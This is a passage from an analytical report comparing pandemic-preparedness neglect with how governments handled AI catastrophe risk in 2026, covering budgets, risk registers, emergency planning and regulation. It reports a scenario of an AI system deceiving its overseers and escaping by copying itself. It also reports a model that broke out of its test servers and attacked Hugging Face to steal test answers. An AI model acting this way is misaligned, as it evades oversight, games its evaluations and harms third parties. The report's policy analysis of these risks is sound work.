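| Artificial intelligence | 90 | 88 | 96 | 93 | 69 |

Respondents knew roughly which risks killed the most people, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual deaths. But their priorities depended more on whether they thought a risk was unfair to its victims and whether protecting people from it was the government's job. Respondents worried far more about drunk driving than about food shortages, yet gave food shortages a much higher priority.

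People thought biological terrorism and pandemics killed similarly small numbers of Americans, but they ranked biological terrorism 23 places higher as a priority for public money. That preference may help explain why the US stockpile held so much anthrax vaccine and so few masks, though only indirectly, because specialists chose what went into the stockpile.

Friedman's explanation doesn't fit pandemics especially well. People considered them fairly unfair to victims and largely the government's responsibility, so one might expect them to rank higher than 37th in priority. Their low rank for deaths may have held them back. That rank was accurate at the time, since pandemics tied with asteroids and nuclear war for the fewest recorded deaths, but a count of recent deaths leaves out rare, severe pandemics. Cancer, heart disease, terrorism and child abuse took the first four places for both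 worry and priority. Fear probably does raise demand for spending when it is strong enough, but before 2020 most Americans weren't that afraid of pandemics.

### Nothing to show for the work

When preparation succeeds, it can be hard to tell that it did anything, because nobody can see how large an outbreak would otherwise have been. Programmers around the world spent years fixing computers that might have failed on January 1, 2000. When little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Politicians can also expect a successor to get the credit for preparation they pay for now, as Good Authority pointed out early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

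Experiments suggest that people support preparedness less when they can't see its results. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and disaster relief. People who received no information gave about $44 million to preparation. Those who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more. *Correcting Myopia* (Weller and Jamieson, 2024) reports two experiments on public health and COVID-19, with over 3,400 people, which also found that information about effectiveness can change opinions on preparedness.

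An increase of $5 million out of $100 million is modest for such a striking claim. Healy and Malhotra also found no reward from voters for even the largest preparedness projects, or for projects that a president began and finished within one term. So making projects bigger or faster may not be enough. They couldn't measure news coverage, which might matter more.

Work with no visible result is also the easiest to postpone when something urgent comes up. The best-documented case is Britain, where officials paused pandemic work explicitly to plan for a no-deal Brexit. The pause was understandable, since a no-deal Brexit had a date, the pandemic could have been decades away, and a one-year delay does little harm. But the same argument can be made every year, so the work can be put off indefinitely.

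Some fields sustain preventive work even though its benefits are hard to see. Members of the International Energy Agency have kept emergency oil stocks for decades, and airlines keep inspecting their planes even when none crash. Governments require both by treaty or law, so nobody has to show each year that the spending prevented something. Preventive programs seem to suffer most from a lack of visible results when their funding is optional.

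### False alarms

If experts warn of a disaster that doesn't happen, people may ignore them the next time. Tornadoes provide better evidence of this than pandemics because there are many more warnings to study. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues later surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern US and found that a county's actual record of false alarms didn't predict whether people took shelter.

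The history of pandemics only modestly supports this explanation. Congress paid for a large influenza program in 2005 despite the embarrassment of 1976. The backlash after 2009 may have done more harm, especially in France, but the US also let its mask reserve run down without any comparable scandal. Members of Congress who cut the stockpile's budget talked mostly about the deficit.

False alarms may still do harm by giving people a respectable reason for cuts they wanted anyway. This effect would be hard to detect in the record, because an official who wants to save money will cite the last false alarm whether or not it influenced the decision.

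### One body pays and others benefit

Suppose a country could reduce the world's expected losses from new diseases by $1 billion a year by spending $100 million a year on detecting them. If that country would suffer 4% of the losses, it would gain $40 million a year from the program. The total benefit to the world would be ten times the program's cost, but the country that pays for it would have a net loss of $60 million a year.

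The same thing happens inside countries, as when France left hospitals to buy their own respirator masks. A hospital that keeps thousands of spare masks pays the whole cost, while the patients and hospitals around it share the benefit of a smaller outbreak. When several levels of government are involved, each can also hope that another will pay.

This explains the shortage of international funding, but it is a poor explanation for the US failure to maintain its mask reserve, which the US had enough reason to do for its own benefit. Maintaining the reserve would have cost about $20 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the US alone could expect to lose from pandemics, and nearly all the benefit would have gone to Americans.

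### What governments did after COVID-19

If governments had neglected pandemics mainly because few people had experienced a severe one, COVID-19 should have ended that neglect. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years. The largest share was for vaccines, with the aim of having one ready for wide use within about 100 days of identifying a new threat. The administration wanted at least $15 billion to start, as part of a large bill that Democrats hoped to pass without Republican votes.

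Preparedness funding was at risk even before the plan appeared. In July 2021, while Americans were still dying of COVID-19, the polling memo *Voters Support Investing in Pandemic Preparedness*, by Bankman-Fried and Winter, warned that Democrats might drop it from the bill. A second memo, *Support For Investing in Pandemic Preparedness is Resilient to Partisan Arguments*, reported strong support for spending $30 billion, even after voters had heard arguments against it. An advocacy group for pandemic preparedness helped run that poll, so it may overstate support. The bill stalled in December 2021. In March 2022, President Biden requested about $82 billion over five years, but Congress didn't provide it. The smaller law that replaced the stalled bill that August had no money for the plan either.

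Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemics at the end of 2022, but the Trump administration left it with almost no staff in 2025. That May, the White House proposed ending the Hospital Preparedness Program, whose budget had already fallen by half between 2003 and 2019. Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund ‘wasteful’* reported that the White House called the program "wasteful and unfocused" in its budget request and argued that states and cities should pay for their own plans. Texas officials said they probably could not replace the money in the short term because their budget was already final through August 2027.

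Congress had not settled the matter when the government shut down that October. The year's grants went out nearly three months late. By then the agency that runs the program had lost 81% of its staff in a year, according to a New York Times count that Healthbeat cites.

Britain also gave up some of the testing capacity it had built. It opened a very large laboratory in Leamington Spa in 2021 and closed it in early 2023. The government couldn't reasonably have kept all its capacity running with so few samples to test, but mass testing was the ability it had most obviously lacked in 2020.

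Governments did more internationally. WHO's members strengthened the International Health Regulations in 2024 and adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Global Issues' *The race to build a pandemic-proof world* (2026) describes the agreement as the first binding global accord on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response. But it isn't in force. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens, and 60 countries must then ratify it.

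The dispute over the annex is mainly about who pays and who benefits. A country that finds a new virus and shares it quickly helps vaccine makers everywhere, but during COVID-19 poorer countries waited longest for vaccines. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce in a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. The annex must turn this into rules. By September 2026 negotiators had held eight rounds of talks, and WHO's director-general admitted that progress was "slow", as Cullinan (2026) reported in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*. The World Health Assembly will take up the annex again in May 2027.

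The UN General Assembly met to discuss pandemics on September 25, 2026. ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026) noted that wars, natural disasters and artificial intelligence had drawn attention there away from pandemics, although the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record was spreading in Congo. Governments had meant to approve a joint declaration. In a July draft, the United Nations (2026) called the world "still insufficiently prepared". The US objected to what it called "divisive ideologies" and to mentions of the unfinished annex, and the European Union wanted more accountability for how money is spent.

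The UN General Assembly adopted the pandemic declaration on October 12 by 153 votes to 3, with the US, Israel and Argentina against, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). The declaration isn't binding. The US, which has the world's largest economy, has also left WHO, the main body that coordinates responses to outbreaks.

Some parts of preparedness have improved. Laboratories can now design a vaccine within days of receiving a virus's genetic sequence, and many countries test sewage for early signs of disease. In 2021, WHO set up a center for outbreak intelligence that aims to detect new threats within 24 hours. In 2022, donors set up a World Bank fund for preparedness in poorer countries, with about $1.4 billion in initial pledges. That is a lot compared with the roughly $4 billion of preparedness aid over the previous twenty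 years, but WHO and the World Bank had estimated that international funding was about $10.5 billion a year too low.

The US mask reserve recovered too. In January 2022 the stockpile held more than 700 million N95s, several times as many as before the 2009 pandemic, and the government gave 400 million of them to the public. Most of the rest are probably now near the end of a five-year shelf life, so officials face the same decision about replacing masks that they faced after 2009.

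### Which causes fit the record best

The explanations can be compared by what each would have led someone to expect in 2020.

| Proposed cause | Expected after COVID-19 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of experience | A large and lasting rise in readiness | A large rise, with major US cuts by 2025 |
| Voters don't want prevention | Little public support | Most Americans surveyed in 2023 still put prevention before relief |
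| No visible results, and more urgent business | Interest fades as other problems appear | Wars and AI displaced pandemics at the UN |
| False alarms | More trust in warnings, since this one was right | Politicians lost interest anyway |
| One body pays and others benefit | Disputes over who pays | The annex is unfinished, and the White House wants states to pay for hospital readiness |

Lack of experience can't be the main cause. Bechtel and Mannino found that Americans who had been through a natural disaster were no more willing to pay for preparation than those who hadn't. This was true whether they measured exposure by people's own accounts or by recorded damage and injuries in their counties. Experience still matters under some conditions. South Korea built up its defenses after MERS, and Taiwan did the same after SARS. The experiments on rare events also suggest that people will react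 strongly to a recent disaster and then less over time, which is roughly what happened in the US.

When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, support for more spending on prevention had fallen by only about 7 points on a 100-point scale, although many Americans had come to resent the COVID-19 closures and mandates and some may now associate preparedness with them. Even most Trump voters had said in 2021 that the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19. Hostility to preparation was probably stronger among some politicians than among their voters.

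The record best supports the explanation that preparation produces few visible results and governments keep putting more urgent business first. This fits Britain before 2020, the American masks and much of what has happened since. Disputes over who pays are the next best supported explanation, and they account for the international failures better than the national ones. Friedman's findings help explain which threats got money, but say less about why readiness lapsed. The explanation based on false alarms has the weakest support, except perhaps in France.

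This ranking is partly a judgment, because several causes were usually present at once and can't be tested separately. Preparations seem to have lasted longer where a law or treaty required them, as with oil stocks, than where their funding had to be renewed every year. But governments may pass such laws mainly for hazards they already take seriously. If so, a legal requirement for mask stockpiles might have lapsed too.

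## How societies are treating AI catastrophe in 2026

Worry about an AI catastrophe is newer than worry about pandemics and seems to be growing. Public spending on AI safety is very small in the United States and rising in Britain, and neither country has much of a plan for an AI emergency. But it is hard to call the US government neglectful, because in June 2026 it forced a company to withdraw its two best models.

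### Who fears an AI catastrophe

Americans used to worry little about AI, which ranked 90th of 100 risks in Friedman's survey before COVID-19. By June 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to the Pew Research Center. In a YouGov poll the same month, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

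Neither figure shows how AI ranks against other concerns. People can tell a pollster they are somewhat concerned without giving anything up, and those who worry about AI in daily life may be thinking of their jobs. Both polls were also taken before the events of 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* noted that tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models led to security incidents that year. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described growing public anxiety about AI agents that had escaped their makers' control.

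The evidence on what experts think is better. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIT survey in full. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The survey drew 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again assuming that both make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

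| Risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years, current practices | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 22% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 17% | 9% |

The experts estimated that practical efforts would cut the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to five, but all 24 risks would still have more than a 5% chance.

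These alarming numbers cover more than the chance that AI will kill a great many people. Losses of more than $100 billion also counted as catastrophic, as did comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The team had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. The estimates for environmental harm and unemployment both stayed above 10% even with practical efforts, and the experts who gave them were probably not picturing a million deaths. Adding the estimates for all 18 risks would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap, and the experts never estimated that chance.

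The way the experts were recruited may also have raised the estimates. Some volunteered through a public form, and such volunteers are likely to be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. The team also invited 826 people, directly or through other participants, and 163 of them finished the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practiced forecasters do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but those estimates were for an event that kills at least 800 million people.

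Even the lower estimates are not negligible. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths is 80,000 expected deaths, and a 0.35% chance is 2.8 million. Spread over about eight years, that is between 10,000 and 350,000 a year, while Fan and colleagues estimated 720,000 a year for pandemic influenza. So someone who thinks the Delphi experts exaggerate could still believe that AI deserves between about 1% and 50% as much effort as pandemic influenza. The forecasts are several years old and the range is wide, but the upper half of the range would justify a good deal of spending.

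### What Britain spends

Britain has the better-funded government body for testing advanced AI. The AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many from AI companies and universities. It tests leading models before their release and studies whether people could lose control of them. It also gives research grants. Industry pays for some of its work on making AI behave as intended, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is a small share of the institute's resources, but it could create a small conflict of interest because the institute tests OpenAI's models.

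In October 2026 the government announced much more funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for the institute, £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defense. If the institute's money is spread over three years, its annual budget will rise by about 60%. The three items total £415 million, more than half of the package for AI safety and British technology firms, which Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put at more than £700 million.

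Some of this is really pandemic preparedness. The biological program includes £65 million for disease surveillance and for drugs, vaccines and similar products against priority pathogens, which would be useful whether or not a pathogen was made with AI. The other £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the laboratory free use of their models, worth up to £200 million at the companies' own prices, or twice the government's contribution.

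Britain still spends more on promoting AI than on making it safe. UKRI, which distributes public research money, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. That is £400 million a year, about six times the testing institute's budget before the increase. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* adds £2 billion for computing capacity by 2030 and up to £500 million for British AI companies. The comparison is a little unfair, because UKRI also funds work on AI whose decisions people can understand, which may help with safety, and because a testing institute doesn't need as much money as the industry it tests.

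### What the United States spends

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In an April letter asking for more funding, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) noted that Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which the center received $10 million. The center's share is about half of what it would have cost each year to maintain the mask reserve that the US let run down after 2009. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October.

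Almost everyone involved seems to agree that the center needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the White House asked to raise the center's budget to $28 million for fiscal year 2027. The same request would cut NIST as a whole by 28%, not counting projects added by individual members of Congress, so the center was evidently a priority.

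The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns the center a long list of duties, including testing American and foreign models, writing standards and bringing experts into government. The think tank IFP estimated what these duties would cost, including the staff and computing each would take.

| | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Congress's allocation for 2026 | $10 million |
| The same, including part of a federal loan | $15 million |
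| IFP's estimate for a minimal center | $26 million |
| White House request for 2027 | $28 million |
| IFP's estimate for all the assigned tasks | $84 million |
| Britain's AI Security Institute before the October increase | about $89 million |
| Obernolte's estimate | close to $100 million |

IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. This looks too high. Britain's government spends roughly £1.4 trillion a year and the US federal government about $7 trillion, so the US equivalent of Britain's £66 million, as a share of spending, is around $350 million. IFP is arguing for a bigger budget, but its $84 million estimate is more careful and close to what Britain spends.

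The US spends more on AI safety than the center's $10 million. Intelligence agencies and the Energy Department also have relevant experts, and the companies test their own models. As with biodefense, the total depends on what one counts. But the center is the only one of these bodies whose main job is to assess advanced AI for the rest of the government, and money alone would not solve its problems. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was filling in, ABC News reported.

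The center has also stopped publishing its test results. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a June 26 letter asking two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered the center to stop, although ABC News dates Congress's questions to August. Former officials say the administration more recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention, though the White House pandemic office that Wasil cited as a model had almost no staff by 2025.

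### AI in Britain's risk assessment

Britain's risk assessment at least covered influenza. It is less clear that it covers an AI emergency.

The public register is based on the confidential National Security Risk Assessment. Mengesha and colleagues describe three ways the process tends to leave out an AI catastrophe. Officials don't assess emerging risks more than two years ahead. They exclude events with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a given year. They also treat AI as a chronic risk, a long-running problem that gradually makes other things worse, rather than an acute risk, which strikes as a distinct emergency.

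The first two claims rest on work from 2018 and 2021, and the first needs qualifying. The government's 2023 National Risk Register uses a five-year horizon for accidents and natural hazards, as the Delphi study did, but keeps a two-year horizon for deliberate attacks. The longer horizon should help with an accidental loss of control, but a terrorist's use of AI three years from now would still fall outside the two-year horizon.

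The likelihood floor probably matters less than it sounds. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, some 2,000 times the floor. Even the lowest forecast from the tournaments, 0.01% over about eight years, is slightly above the floor when converted to a yearly rate. An official who accepted any of these figures could not exclude AI as too unlikely. The harder problem is that the process requires a likelihood estimate, so an official who thinks nobody can make one has an easy reason to leave the risk out.

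Treating AI as a chronic risk has more practical consequences. Government documents confirm this classification, since the 2023 register named AI among its chronic risks and a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* followed in 2025. For an acute risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, and departments and local responders plan for it. A chronic risk has no such scenario, so nobody has to work out who would shut down a dangerous model or how.

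The classification is partly right, because AI may well cause slow harm to jobs or public trust. The register also includes cyberattacks and biological attacks as acute risks, and plans for those attacks would be useful whether or not the attackers used AI. The clearest omission is an emergency in which people lose control of an AI system. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues judged that existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency without special preparation, but were much less ready for a loss of control.

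Britain can prepare for a sudden AI crisis through the National Capabilities Assessment, which the Cabinet Office now runs under the 2025 Resilience Action Plan. The assessment checks what the government can do in an emergency without first ranking the emergencies. The 2026 assessment covered 23 capabilities, and for the first time the government had people look for weaknesses in it. Mengesha and colleagues consider it the only working British channel for such preparation, but found no body responsible for deciding what a sudden AI crisis would require. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science also published five possible AI futures for 2030. Every emergency that Mengesha and colleagues imagined fits at least two of them, so officials have already accepted that the world could develop in ways that make these emergencies possible.

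### Exercises and response plans

In 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the best-known American exercises on AI, two tabletop exercises with companies and foreign partners about security incidents involving AI systems. It used the results to write a playbook on how companies and the government should share information during these incidents, which it published in January 2025. This is better follow-up than Exercise Alice got, but the exercises were about cybersecurity, and sharing information under the playbook is voluntary. Neither government has published anything comparable to Cygnus or Crimson Contagion, though officials may have rehearsed something larger in private.

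*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US would cope with three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing an advanced model, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to make biological weapons. In the first scenario, a company uses AI to speed up its research tenfold. Tests suggest that the system can nearly deceive the people overseeing it, and the safety staff fear it will soon be able to escape and copy itself to another data center. The company keeps using it because a less careful rival might otherwise overtake it. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously.

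Several of the ten recommendations follow directly from this story. The government would regularly interview employees at AI companies, run a hotline staffed by people who understand the subject, and place inspectors inside the companies, as it does at nuclear plants. Other recommendations are familiar from pandemics, including a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills, clear responsibilities for each agency, and written plans that specify what would trigger them. The lack of a trigger was the clearest mistake of the 1976 vaccination program, and uncertainty about who was in charge was the first problem that Crimson Contagion exposed. Wasil and colleagues also noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI.

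Researchers have since filled in parts of this. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote about preparing for AI security incidents in September 2025, and RAND published an outline of a plan for loss of control a month later. In March 2026 Chatham House looked back at the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, and found that officials had built their response networks during each crisis instead of beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues observe that this work mostly treats one kind of emergency at a time. It is also mostly advice from outside government, which gives nobody the authority to take steps such as switching off a data center.

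Many AI companies have their own plans, which name dangerous abilities and commit the company to adding safeguards if a model acquires them. The thresholds that trigger these safeguards differ considerably between companies, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. In February 2026, Anthropic made any slowdown of its own conditional on rivals taking verifiable measures.

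These plans also assume that governments will be able to respond. New laws in Europe and the US require companies to report serious incidents, but a report is useful only if the official who receives it can act on it. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 13 government capabilities would need preparation before a crisis. The exact number means little, but governments probably could not improvise most of these capabilities.

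The US had something like an unplanned exercise in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Both were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. By IFP's account, the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hurriedly formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA, which protects the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos. IFP uses the episode to argue for a larger center, but the delay at CISA is a specific failure that a rehearsal might have exposed.

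### Forceful action in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it was not meant to require licenses. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October Lawfare analysis calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in its title.

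This is a stronger step than anything governments did about pandemics in a year without a major outbreak. Whether it was an overreaction depends on what officials knew and whether a milder step would have worked, which outsiders can't easily judge. The center no longer publishes its test results, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing arrangement. WHO faced similar complaints of secrecy after the 2009 pandemic.

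The states have gone about it more openly. The table draws on The Paypers and on the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| State | In force | Main duties for large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
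| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar to California, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. The laws are far less demanding than the rules Breyer complained about. They may still be a burden where their requirements conflict, but they don't stop anyone from building or selling a model.

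The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On September 29, leading companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who asked them for "tremendous self-policing", as ABC News reported. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would check compliance. In December, according to Reuters, the White House announced that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they are supposed to choose auditors before knowing what the controls must achieve.

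Congress has drafted a lot of AI legislation but passed none of the main bills. In early June, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which included a section on the Commerce Department's center. Later that month, the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Obernolte that would make the center permanent in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By December, the newsletter Transformer counted three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before an advanced model's release. Another would put government evaluators inside AI companies, as Wasil and colleagues had recommended, but most of that proposal's measures would take 18 months to start.

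### Is this neglect or overreaction?

US spending looks like neglect by the stated-requirement test. The administration gave the center a list of tasks, then requested about a third of what IFP estimates they would cost. Congress had provided about an eighth of that estimate. The test is imperfect because the tasks are recommendations and IFP wants the money spent. But the White House's own request was nearly three times the center's allocation.

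The expected-loss test is rougher, but it points the same way. The Delphi experts thought practical efforts would lower the five-year chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, or 2 points a year. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the lowest financial loss that counted as one, the benefit is

0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion a year

for the world as a whole. Before Britain's October increase, its institute and the American center cost about $100 million a year together. On the experts' figures, they would pay for themselves by achieving 5% of that reduction. If the experts overstated the reduction tenfold, the two bodies would need to achieve half of it, which is much less certain. The figures leave out every other risk and any loss above the minimum, but they also assume that testing models leads someone to make them safer.

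Britain's funding is harder to criticize. It has built a capable institute and is expanding it before any catastrophe has happened, which is more than most governments did for pandemics. But it is weaker at planning for the emergency itself. The government's own testers could tell it that a model is dangerous, and it might still have nobody responsible for deciding what to do.

The main evidence for overreaction is the June withdrawal. It lasted 19 days and left no permanent ban, so it is not comparable to the halt in nuclear construction after Three Mile Island. But it shows that the government can act abruptly against AI when alarmed, and a serious accident could lead to much longer restrictions.

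Neglect and overreaction may have a common cause. The Commerce Department, which ordered the withdrawal, also houses the center with $10 million and no permanent director. A government with few people who can test a model, and no agreed list of milder measures, is more likely either to do nothing or to order the model off the market. A better-funded center might have justified the withdrawal with evidence or found that a smaller restriction was enough. This explanation is a guess about one episode whose details are still mostly secret, but if it is right, more preparation would also make overreaction less likely.

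## Which causes of pandemic neglect are present for AI

Most of the causes of pandemic neglect also affect efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe, though some are weaker for AI and one is probably stronger.

| Cause of pandemic neglect | Does AI share it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People know the danger mostly from descriptions | Yes, more strongly | No AI catastrophe has happened, and everyday use is mostly harmless |
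| Prevention earns little credit | Yes | Nobody can see the disaster that didn't happen |
| More urgent business comes first | In part | AI gets plenty of attention, but catastrophe competes with other AI issues |
| False alarms use up trust | In part | Many warnings about AI come with dates, which can pass |
| One body pays and others benefit | Yes for companies, less for the US | A company would bear little of the damage from a catastrophe |

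### Learning from descriptions and from daily use

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so everyone who worries about one knows of it from descriptions. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, students who read the odds gave rare losses more weight than those who learned by trying, so descriptions alone might favor action. But more than a billion people now use AI, and nearly all their experience of it is benign. They are closer to the people in later experiments who read the odds, played a few uneventful rounds and then stopped paying to avoid the loss.

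If one use of AI in a million goes wrong badly enough to frighten the user, someone who uses it ten times a day for three years (about 11,000 times) has a 99% chance of never seeing this happen. That person's experience also isn't good evidence about catastrophe, because the systems that worry experts most are often ones companies haven't released.

So far, though, familiarity hasn't calmed people. Americans became more worried about AI between 2021 and 2025, even as its use spread quickly. This may be because they notice how fast the systems improve, or because they are reading more bad news about them.

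AI has also begun to produce warning shots, meaning smaller harmful events that show a larger one is possible. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the servers where the company was testing it. It attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to its cybersecurity test (Wakefield, 2026, *Frontier Panic*). Within weeks a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, one of the main AI bills in Congress (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The act had not become law by December.

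Wiener thinks societies learn from small, repeated losses, so his theory gives some reason for hope if such incidents continue. But SARS and MERS were warnings too, and only a few governments learned much from them.

### Credit for prevention

AI companies can sometimes show what they stopped, which a health agency that stockpiles masks can't do. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it described five cases, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026).

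Some of the people best placed to judge gave Anthropic little credit. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, quotes the virologist Kristian Andersen, who thought many of the examples were basic research with frightening labels. Another virologist, Angela Rasmussen, accused AI companies of promoting imaginary weapons to avoid scrutiny of their own products. Both may be wrong about the cases, but outsiders can't check what would have happened without the block, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming powerful and careful. A government tester would be easier to believe, but the American one no longer publishes its results.

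### Urgent business

AI has been treated as urgent enough that it helped push pandemics aside at the United Nations. But politicians can spend a great deal of time on AI without spending any on the risk of catastrophe, because AI's effects on jobs, electricity and competition with China also need attention.

A country can neglect preparedness even after a disaster, as COVID-19 shows. In August 2026 senators questioned Anthony Fauci, who had been one of the government's main advisers on the pandemic, about decisions made years before. The hearing included little about how the country would do better next time, according to CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*. Congress could likewise respond to an AI accident by arguing for years about which company was at fault.

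Delaying preparation may also do more harm for AI than it did for pandemics. Putting off pandemic work for a year did little harm in most years, because the danger was about the same the next year. But if AI systems keep improving quickly, a plan finished a year late may cover systems that companies have already replaced.

### False alarms

Warnings about AI often include a date, which pandemic warnings seldom did. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years, as Georgetown Security Studies Review noted. The three years ended in the summer of 2026 without such an attack. This doesn't refute Amodei, because he was predicting what AI would make possible. But the same defense applied to David Nabarro's 2005 bird flu warning, and people still discounted later warnings.

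More of the dates given in warnings about AI are approaching. *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026) reports that one researcher put the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2030 at over 10%. Someone who gives a 10% chance thinks there is a 90% chance that humanity will survive past that date and that they will look foolish, even if the warning was reasonable.

This cause probably deserves less weight than the others, because it explained little of the neglect of pandemics.

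### Who pays and who benefits

A company that delays a model to make it safer pays the whole cost, while its rivals and everyone else share the benefit. The courts can't fully correct this. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion in damage, it could pay for at most 5% of the damage, a problem Wiener calls underdeterrence.

The US government has a stronger incentive to act than smaller countries do. In the earlier example of a $100 million program that saves the world $1 billion a year, a country with 4% of the losses had no reason to pay. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if its share of the losses were the same, the program would save it $250 million a year. Most of the leading AI companies are also under its jurisdiction. It therefore has good reason to act alone, but it also had good reason to maintain its mask reserve before COVID-19 and didn't do so.

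Britain doesn't fit this explanation well. It produces only about 3% of world output but has the better-funded testing institute. The government may hope to attract AI companies or gain influence abroad, and neither benefit depends on preventing a catastrophe.

### Companies that governments can stop

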